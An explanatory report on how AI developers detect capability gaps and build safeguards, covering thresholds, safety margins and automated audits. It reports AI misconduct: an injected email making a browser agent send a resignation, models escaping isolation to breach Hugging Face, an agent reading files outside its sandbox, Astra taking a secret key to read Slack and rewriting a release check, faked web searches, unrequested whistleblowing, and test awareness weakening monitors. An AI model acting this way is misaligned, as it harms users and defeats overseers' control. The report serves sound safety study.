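# Finding Capability Gaps in AI Models Early and Turning Them into Safeguards

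## What a capability gap is and how it leads to a safeguard

AI developers test their models to learn what the models can do, where they fail and how people could misuse them. They use the results to decide what protections each model needs. Most formal testing concerns severe dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and dangerous autonomous behavior by the models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published frameworks that tie test results to decisions about training and release, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association. AI models do a growing share of the testing.

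In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. The older model had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When the team re-ran the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had not trained the model for this skill, which came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and also found an improvement over earlier models. Neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust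 enough for a general release, so the company gave the model only to a limited group of partners who would use it for defence.

The other case comes from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Atlas is a web browser with a built-in AI agent that can read pages, click and type for its user. In a staged demonstration, an attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, treats its instructions as authoritative, and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. In a prompt injection like this one, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, in order to divert it from its user's task. OpenAI retrained the agent against such attacks, and afterwards the agent flagged the email to the user, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says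 AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. A company spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks, so the demonstration is evidence of little more than one repaired failure.

Both cases are capability gaps, which are mismatches between what a model can or cannot do and the abilities its safeguards were designed around. A safeguard is any measure, inside the model or around it, that makes misuse or unintended behaviour less likely or less harmful. Mythos Preview had an uncovered capability, meaning that it could do something harmful that no safeguard adequately covered. The Atlas agent had a weakness, meaning that it lacked a skill needed for safe use, in this case ignoring orders from strangers.

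Because a capability gap is defined by a mismatch, a test score alone cannot show that one exists. Filters that were adequate for a model that almost never completed attacks became inadequate once a successor completed them routinely. An agent that follows planted instructions does little damage if it cannot send email.

A capability gap can also cause harm without a malicious user. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments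 and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work (OpenAI, 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*).

### Restricting strengths, repairing weaknesses

Developers usually restrict a capability they uncover and repair a weakness, because people want the model to keep the capability but not the weakness. Many people want Mythos Preview to keep its skill at attacking software because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the same gains made it better at patching software. Removing the skill would take it from defenders too, and methods for removing skills are poor. The Frontier Model Forum, in a later report on protective measures, warns that stripping all such dual-use knowledge from the training data would severely degrade a model's usefulness, and that modest further training may restore knowledge a developer has deleted. So the developer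 leaves the skill in place and controls who can use it, and for what. By contrast, nobody wants an agent that resigns on a stranger's orders, so OpenAI could train that behaviour away without taking anything from its users.

The rule has exceptions in both directions. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, so it restricts its agent as well as repairing it. The agent asks for confirmation before it completes a purchase or sends an email, and OpenAI advises users to keep it logged out of accounts it does not need. Anthropic's restriction gave software maintainers a head start on repairs outside the model. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. The two kinds of gap can also compound. An agent that can do most of what its user can do in a browser will do it for an attacker if a planted instruction succeeds,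 so every new ability makes an old weakness more dangerous.

### Where a safeguard can sit

A developer can place protection at several points between the model and the harm.

- Training changes the model itself. Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, teach the model to refuse harmful requests, or teach it to disregard planted instructions. Someone who can train the model further may undo the refusals with as little as a few dozen examples, according to the Frontier Model Forum.
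- Classifiers are separate models that label inputs, outputs or internal activity as allowed or disallowed, so that the system can block what the main model would have answered.
- Product limits narrow what the model can touch: its files, accounts and networks, the number of requests it will take, and the actions that wait for a person's approval.
- Access rules decide who gets which abilities. Anthropic's partner programme for Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing, is one example.
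- Monitoring of misuse looks for harmful patterns in how people use the model, often after the fact. Investigators can connect evidence from several accounts, which a filter judging one request at a time has no way of doing.
- Delay means holding back a release or pausing training. It gives the developer time to build the other layers. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused two weeks of training on models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold.

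Developers stack these layers because they expect each of them to fail sometimes. The layers they rely on most depend on the model's stage of development or release. OpenAI described its approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarised in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Once staff or customers use the model, it relies on the model's trained behaviour, classifiers and monitoring instead of isolation. At public release, it adds investigations after the fact.

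### The working cycle

Turning a gap into a safeguard is a repeating cycle. First, developers and outside experts work out who might do serious harm with a model, how they might do it, and what currently stops them. This gives testers a list of dangers to watch for. For the most serious dangers, it also gives them a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which the developer says it will apply stronger safeguards.

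Testers then search for the listed abilities, and for strengths and failures that nobody listed. Anything the model does at least once becomes a candidate, and testers record the conditions under which it happened. One success may be a fluke, so they then measure how reliably the model can repeat it and how much that would help a real attacker. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common methods. Testers can compare the new model with an older one that the developer already judged safe. They can test whether the model has a particular skill that experts think attackers need but lack. Or they can simulate a long stretch of an attack, with and without the model's help, and compare the success rates.

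The developer estimates how large the danger is and who could exploit it, then chooses a safeguard in proportion and says what it will stop. Testers then try to break the safeguard. Decision-makers use the results to estimate the remaining risk and decide whether to release, restrict or delay the model. After release, the developer watches how people use the model, fixes what the earlier steps missed, and uses what it learns to update the list of things to watch next time. For example, Anthropic said that the findings in Mythos Preview's system card, the document a developer publishes to report a model's tests, safeguards and remaining risks, would inform the release of later Claude models and their safeguards.

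A mistake at one step carries over into the next. Nobody designs a test for a danger that is missing from the list, and a low estimate of ability leads to a light safeguard, which may still pass every test its designers thought to set. In the July breach, for example, OpenAI misjudged what a model could do and so left the monitoring off.

### Why findings have to come early

Safeguards take longer to build than tests take to run. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons take days, and that tests for specific dangerous skills take a few days to a couple of weeks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5, the first model of that class for general use, with safeguards against hacking and against questions about sensitive biology, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).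 In between, it planned to try the new safeguards on a less dangerous model, according to its announcement, which Willison quoted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*. If a test takes two weeks and a safeguard takes nine, the developer needs its first warning eleven weeks before the model can do the damage, so tests have to detect signs of the danger before it is present.

That warning is hard to get. One approach is to score partial progress, so that improvement is visible before the first complete success. Anthropic did this with a five-step scale of how badly a model could make a program fail. Opus 4.6 caused well over a hundred crashes at the lowest step but only one at the third. Mythos Preview then reached the top step, complete control of the program, on ten separate targets. Even a graded test had given only a faint signal one model earlier.

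Some developers therefore act before any test shows a dangerous capability. The safety policy template from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes "pre-hazard thresholds", which a model would reach before the thresholds for hazardous abilities. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it would plan as though its new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). Such precautions take effort that is wasted if the danger doesn't arrive, but they spare developers from having to predict exactly which model will be dangerous.

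The value of a finding also depends on when in a model's life it comes. During training, a developer can still change the model easily, and an incident stays inside the developer's own systems if the isolation holds. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught it within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the job two and a half hours later, 日本時事新聞 reports. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added blocks at two independent layers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from that same September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

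The next chance comes before internal use, when employees begin to work with the model outside its isolated environment. At OpenAI, internal use gives the model access to the internet, the company's messages and its source code. The company first tests how the model behaves, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work. If a finding comes after this point but before public release, the developer can still hold the model back. This was true of the finding about Mythos Preview and of OpenAI's September 2026 conclusion, in *Path to Astra*, that its model Astra had reached the company's highest cyber threshold. After release, the developer has less freedom to do this. OpenAI found the resignation attack when Atlas was already in use, and until the update went out, anyone who discovered the same attack could have used it on a real inbox.

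The Frontier Model Forum considers it acceptable to address misuse by people with few resources closer to release, because such misuse generally requires a widely available model. It wants earlier attention for models that might act on their own or deceive their testers, and for abilities that would be valuable to a sophisticated adversary, who might steal the model before its release. Delaying release likewise protects the public only if the developer can contain the model internally, which is where the July breach happened.

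### What AI adds to the work

AI increases the scale, speed and variety of the search for weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on the operating system OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total, and got several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the same model for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning. When OpenAI trained a model to attack its browser agent, the model found strategies that had not appeared in outside reports or in the company's human red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses before others do).

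People then become the bottleneck. Anthropic's contractors checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them, which is good evidence that the findings are real. But thousands more reports were waiting, and each needed a person to confirm it and a maintainer to fix the problem.

More searching also doesn't settle which harms belong on the list. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating its models for persuasiveness in April 2025, although recent ones had already reached "medium" risk on its own scale. That was a decision about which harms deserve attention, and test results can't settle that question or how much risk to accept once the safeguards are in place. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to make named decision-makers formally responsible for accepting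 the remaining risk, and to keep them separate from the people who run the tests. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

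## Deciding which capabilities to watch and when to act

Threat modelling turns a vague fear, such as "AI could help terrorists", into something testers can measure. Experts name the actor, the target and the steps involved, find the step that most limits the actor today, and ask whether a model would remove that limit.

One example is a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and its tests cover five stages of the work, from the first idea to the release of the agent. If the experts conclude that novices mostly fail in the laboratory, where experiments go wrong and no experienced colleague is there to explain why, testers can check whether the model can do that colleague's job. They can give it troubleshooting problems, have specialists grade the answers, and compare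 them with what a novice could find elsewhere. They can also run controlled trials with people. But if the experts decide that novices mostly fail because they can't get materials, a high troubleshooting score is much weaker evidence of danger.

A model that helps with the limiting step can raise the risk far more than one that helps with an easier step. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that the novice has a 50% chance of getting through each of four stages and a 1% chance at the fifth, and that the stages are independent. The chance of completing all five is 1 in 1,600. A model that makes one of the easier stages certain doubles this to 1 in 800. A model that raises the hard stage to 50% brings it to 1 in 32, which is fifty times the original risk. Nobody knows the real percentages, so testers rely on experts to judge which stage is hardest, and they will measure the wrong skill if the experts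 are mistaken.

The limiting step also depends on the actor. For its higher biological threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. Such a team needs little laboratory instruction but lacks one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design a new weapon, so testers have to find out whether the model could do that specialist's work.

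### Which dangers make the list

OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk meets five conditions. The capability must plausibly lead to harm, and progress toward that harm must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that currently qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

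Requiring that a risk be measurable keeps the list practical, but it can also exclude a serious danger because nobody has a good test for it. For example, OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be much more severe than radiological ones, but says nobody can fully study them outside classified settings. It therefore put nuclear and radiological risks in a second group, "research categories", where it works on better threat models and tests. This group also includes sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use.

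OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of capabilities to watch because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still includes a level for harmful manipulation, which Google calls exploratory. So the two companies disagree about which capabilities to watch, even though their models are similar.

### Where the companies draw their lines

All three companies have two levels for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's policy calls its levels "non-novel" and "novel" weapons production. The LessWrong post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* explains that Anthropic's system cards label them CB-1 and CB-2. Google's lower level, the Tracked Capability Level, dates from April 2026.

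| Level | What the model can do | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Tightens security, and adds strong safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| OpenAI: Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without people | Halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
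| Anthropic: CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Maintains classifiers, access controls, red-teaming, bug bounties and security controls |
| Anthropic: CB-2 | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need for a new weapon | Extends protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advises policymakers on detection and response |
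| Google: Tracked | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant, but not severe, harm | Adds proportionate safeguards and reviews the remaining risk before outside release |
| Google: Critical | Help the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Does the same, writes a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable), and applies a higher security level |

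OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower levels cover a novice with a known weapon, and their higher levels cover experts with a new one. Google's levels involve the same actors but increase the amount of harm. A model that was useless to novices but invaluable to a professional team would fit Anthropic's CB-2 well but might not fit either of Google's levels.

Only OpenAI requires a halt at its upper level, Critical. In April 2025 it also wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached that level. OpenAI reports that it announced a revision on 18 August 2026, eleven days after saying that its model Astra might already have Critical cyber abilities.

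The baselines differ too. OpenAI compares its model's help with the tools of 2021, while Google uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. For CB-2, Anthropic uses a world with only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline stops a developer from comparing each model only with the last one, which could make each increase in danger look small even as the total grew.

None of these definitions includes a number. Words like "meaningful" and "significantly" leave the decision to the company's own experts. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new Tracked levels but criticises Google's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's safeguards at the High level, saying it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

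### The margin below the threshold

Because safeguards take time to build, a developer sets a warning level below the threshold. Google's "alert threshold" is meant to flag that a model may reach a Critical level before the next full assessment. Its Tracked levels are not warnings of this kind, but mark a smaller harm that calls for its own safeguards.

The gap between warning and threshold has to cover two periods of progress: the wait until the next test, and the time engineers need to build the safeguard. As a formula:

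margin = pace of progress × (interval between tests + time to build the safeguard)

Suppose the threshold is 80 points on a 100-point test, models gain 3 points a month, the developer tests every 2 months, and a safeguard takes 3 months to build. The margin is 3 × (2 + 3) = 15 points, so the warning level is 65. In the worst case, a model scores just under 65 and the developer doesn't act. Two months later the model scores about 71, and the developer starts building the safeguard. Three months after that, the model reaches 80 just as the safeguard is ready. If the test can be wrong by 4 points, the developer should lower the warning level to 61.

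If progress doubles to 6 points a month, the margin should grow to 30 points and the warning level should fall to 50. A developer that leaves the warning level at 65 has only two and a half months between the warning and the threshold, which is not enough time to build the safeguard. Even if it tested every day, it would have to start building earlier or hold the model back.

The formula assumes that progress is steady and that the score tracks the real danger. Mythos Preview's jump in writing Firefox attacks shows how badly the first assumption can fail. Anthropic also found the margin hard to measure. Its first policy promised a sixfold buffer in the scale of training, but in October 2024 the company admitted that it had not built its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that it could not predict buffers with confidence using its techniques (Anthropic, 2026). It had relied on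 observation and rough predictions instead, and thought the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

In the same update, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushing elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance in a test. Better elicitation makes testers less likely to underestimate a model, but a longer interval requires a wider margin. In the first example above, three more months between tests would add 9 points to the margin.

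Google says it may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress outpaces the buffer. It may also update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if Google judges that the model is still far from the Critical level. This makes sense when the threshold was too sensitive, but it also lets a company in a hurry use up its buffer without appearing to break a rule.

### When nobody can rule the danger out

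A developer can add safeguards only once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, or it can add them unless tests show that the ability is absent. An ambiguous result allows release without the safeguards under the first rule but triggers them under the second. The second rule, usually called "cannot rule out", moves the burden of proof from the people who suspect danger to the people who want to go ahead.

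OpenAI applied this rule to Astra. After a few days of preliminary tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities, and it announced this the next day, 7 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it tightened isolation and network limits, paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It did not confirm the Critical level until 1 September, so the rule led it to begin adding protections more than three weeks before it was sure. Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while still uncertain whether the model had reached the relevant threshold.

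The rule depends on tests that can show a model lacks a capability, and easy tests do this best. A model that fails basic troubleshooting questions can't tutor a novice through a weapons project, though one that passes them may still be a poor tutor. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. As models improve, they pass all the easy tests, and developers lose their simplest way to rule out a capability.

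Anthropic has run into this problem with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 it judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold, but said that ruling out that the model had crossed it was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage even though it had judged the model to be below the threshold.

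A confident finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability can also rest on the views of only a few experts. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, largely because the model performed poorly when experts probed its judgement and ideas. The outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that these evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. Feedback from so few people is weak support for a claim about what a well-funded weapons team could do, though that doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong.

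Taken literally, a "cannot rule out" standard would restrict almost every capable model, because no test can completely prove that a capability is absent. Developers still have to say how much evidence is enough. In practice, Anthropic has applied the standard less strictly. It judged that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, and introduced protections in response to both. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues for published intermediate levels so that outsiders could follow such decisions.

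### Whether the rules should bind

Thresholds began as promises known as "if-then" commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a definition in which a developer must have protections Y in place if a model has capability X, and will delay if it needs to. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy, under which the company might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

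The case for such rules is that a company sets them before it has a finished model and a launch date to protect, and that outsiders can check whether it kept them. The rules also put staff under a deadline to build the protections, which Anthropic still counts among the successes of its earlier policy.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral pledge. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it will not commit to following the recommendations if others don't. Its main argument is that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases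 AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which protections will be enough.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes safety goals, grades its own progress, and issues a risk report every three to six months. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that it finished one of these goals, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. Anthropic still promises that if it has a model that can largely automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as it needs to make a strong case that the risk is contained.

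Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust because Anthropic abandoned promises, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. The LessWrong discussion adds that the quoted definition makes no exception for cases where rivals refuse to slow down. But the text it comes from did warn that responsible developers might end up as the only ones keeping such rules.

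Anthropic's competition argument is a forecast, and the company says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The argument is more convincing against a long pause than a short one, and Anthropic has since shown that it is willing to stop for a while. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company announced a voluntary pause in the general release of new frontier models on 30 November 2026. A voluntary pause can protect people as well as a promised one, but nobody outside the company could have counted on it.

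The other two companies make allowances for competitors as well. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering the requirements won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival. Google can treat weak protections on a comparable public model as a reason to accept releasing its own.

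### What California and the EU require

Rules that applied to every developer would answer much of Anthropic's objection. The company's policy says that outside bodies should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Anthropic's chief executive proposes principles for such legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

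Some rules already exist, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for them. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet two sets of rules. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the company to explain how it assesses, manages and reduces catastrophic risks, and the framework serves as that explanation. For the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, it publicly summarizes how OpenAI assesses and reduces systemic risks and protects its models from theft and tampering. OpenAI also has procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities within legal deadlines.

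Because of these rules, OpenAI covers more harms than it chose to in its own *Preparedness Framework*. The governance framework covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the *Preparedness Framework* sets its threshold at thousands of deaths. The governance framework also includes harmful manipulation, although OpenAI has not yet set detailed risk tiers for it and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. For every model it releases under the governance framework, OpenAI documents why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable changes could undermine that judgement.

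But OpenAI still sets its own risk tiers and safety margins, and decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. By its account, the two sets of rules require a company to explain its limits but largely let the company choose them.

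## Using AI to search for unexpected strengths and weaknesses

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, so it can only reveal abilities and failures that its writers thought to ask about. Benchmarks also go out of date. Anthropic points out that their questions can end up in the training data of later models, and that models can improve until a test no longer measures anything interesting. Developers therefore also use AI models to search for unanticipated abilities and failures. A model can invent new tasks, stage long scenarios for another model to act in, or redo real work that an older model has done.

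### Inventing new tasks

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, the "scientist", invent tests for another, the "subject". The same model can play both roles. The search runs in a loop:

1. The scientist reads a random sample from an archive of earlier tasks. At first the archive holds only trivial ones, such as repeating "Hello, world!"
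2. The scientist proposes a new family of tasks and writes it as a program, with instructions for the subject and a way to score the answers. It checks the program for errors and adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject.
3. The software finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist discards the proposal unless it is "interestingly new" compared with them.
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. Code scores the answers if only one can be right, and a judge model scores the rest.
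5. The tasks enter the archive. If the subject solves them consistently, the software logs a capability, and if it fails consistently, a failure mode.

At the end, the software groups the tasks into clusters, and the scientist writes a report on the surprising results in each.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o both proposing and attempting the tasks, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 clusters, from Sudoku to legal interpretation. About a fifth of the proposals were still new at the end, so the search had not run out of new tasks. In one task, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat". It did the first two but did not replace "dog". It also got a sequence of three arithmetic operations wrong. Yet it solved a 17-clue logic riddle that Lu and colleagues could not find online. A smaller model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, got stuck on a similar riddle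 and repeated the same few deductions until it ran out of space.

These models date from 2024, so the specific failures are out of date, but they show how uneven a model's abilities can be. Someone who had watched GPT-4o solve the riddle probably wouldn't have thought to check whether it could swap one word for another.

The results also depend on which model acts as the scientist. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 invented the tasks for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 new ones in 46 clusters, and many of the tasks were stranger. One task was to invent a language for an underwater species that navigates by echo. GPT-4o did this well, but it is unclear what a developer should do with that information. The loop selects for novelty and does not check whether safe use depends on a missing skill or whether anyone could do harm with a new one. People have to work that out afterwards.

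### Staging scenarios

Some failures appear only during long tasks, when a model has tools and must decide how far to go. Researchers can look for these with automated behavioural audits. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, a researcher describes in ordinary language what to investigate. An auditor model then writes the target model's instructions, plays its user, invents tools for it and makes up their results. If a conversation reveals nothing useful, the auditor can rewind it and try something else. A judge model scores each transcript for qualities such as deception, and people read the most worrying ones.

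In a pilot with 14 models and 111 scenario descriptions, the auditor gave models routine office work at fictional companies and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Several models with broad access and freedom to act tried to report the company without being asked, sometimes even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects that the models were following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm.

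Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made it harder for models to notice they are being tested. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, is a joint project with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute.

Petri finds examples of a behaviour, and *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures how often the behaviour occurs. A researcher specifies one behaviour. Models then work out what would count as an example, write many scenarios that might bring it out, act them out with the target model, and score each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Because the scenarios are meant to provoke the behaviour, this share is useful for comparing models but can't predict how often ordinary users will see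 the behaviour.

To check Bloom, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd traits, one at a time, and tested whether the tool could tell these models from the normal versions. It could for nine of the traits. The tenth was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the normal model promoted itself just as much.

By September 2026 these audits had become large. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. For each model it compared, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. The investigator models were the earlier Mythos 5 and a "helpful-only" version of it (one without safeguards). Some sessions gave the target model real tools on isolated computers, or continued real Anthropic work sessions. Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than another recent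 model, Opus 5, partly because it more readily accepted claims of authority that it couldn't verify. It behaved better than Mythos 5 and was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits.

Anthropic lists seven blind spots in the audit. Most sessions are in English, and few involve very long tasks, teams of agents or tasks that are impossible without breaking the rules. Simulated scenarios may not unfold as real ones would, and flaws in the isolated computers can show the model that it is being tested. The audit also doesn't test for subtle misbehaviour after a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block.

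Outside evaluators, not these internal tests, caught Anthropic's recent incidents. In one, a partner gave Fable 5.1 an isolated environment and access to a compiler outside it, and the model used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then found that Fable 5 had done the same thing earlier. Anthropic rated the incident low severity because the model hid nothing and changed nothing outside the test. But Fable 5.1 did this in only one of thousands of trials, so an audit that runs each scenario about twice would probably miss it, even if one of the scenarios matched the situation.

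### Replaying real work

Deployment simulation tests a new model on real conversations between users and an existing model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI removed identifying information from such conversations, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. They then searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and used a grader model to count the known kinds. The share of replies that the grader flags is a forecast of how common the behaviour will be after release. Once the model is public, the developer can check the forecast by running the same grader on real conversations.

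The team studied about 1.3 million conversations across four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. In that period, the only important new misbehaviour it knew of in ChatGPT was "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Looking back, the team found that a simulation would have revealed this before release. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour.

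In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues report that the simulation's forecasts of how often behaviours would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5. When a behaviour's frequency changed by at least that factor and the team could compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test. But for GPT-5.4 it predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Across all 20 behaviours tracked for that model, it did no better on the team's main measure than assuming that nothing would change. The team traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and engineers can reduce those differences.

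Replaying a coding agent's work is harder because the agent reads files, runs commands and contacts other systems. An unreleased model doing this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools, giving it the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, and examples of real tool responses. When a judge model had to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator didn't have these materials, the judge chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

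OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports using this method on 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company. Both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redid the last step of each task. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, defined as something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Milder flags fell from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra. However, Astra searched for credentials such as passwords and keys more often than Sol did.

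In one of the serious cases, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read the company's Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a script that allowed releases only from the main branch, so it could release an emergency change from an unreviewed branch. Someone writing a test for dangerous behaviour would be unlikely to start with a request about duplicate notifications.

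There are two reasons to be cautious about this improvement. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI removed the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Some of the drop may also be misbehaviour that the monitor could no longer detect, which is harder to rule out. The monitor relied on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra's is less likely to contain incriminating information.

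### Choosing between the searches

| Search | What it can discover | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tasks | Odd strengths and failures that nobody listed | About ten cents a task, plus people's time to sort the results | Tasks that are new but that nobody cares about |
| Behavioural audits | Harmful choices in rare or dangerous situations | Writing scenarios and reading transcripts | A judge with the same blind spots as the target |
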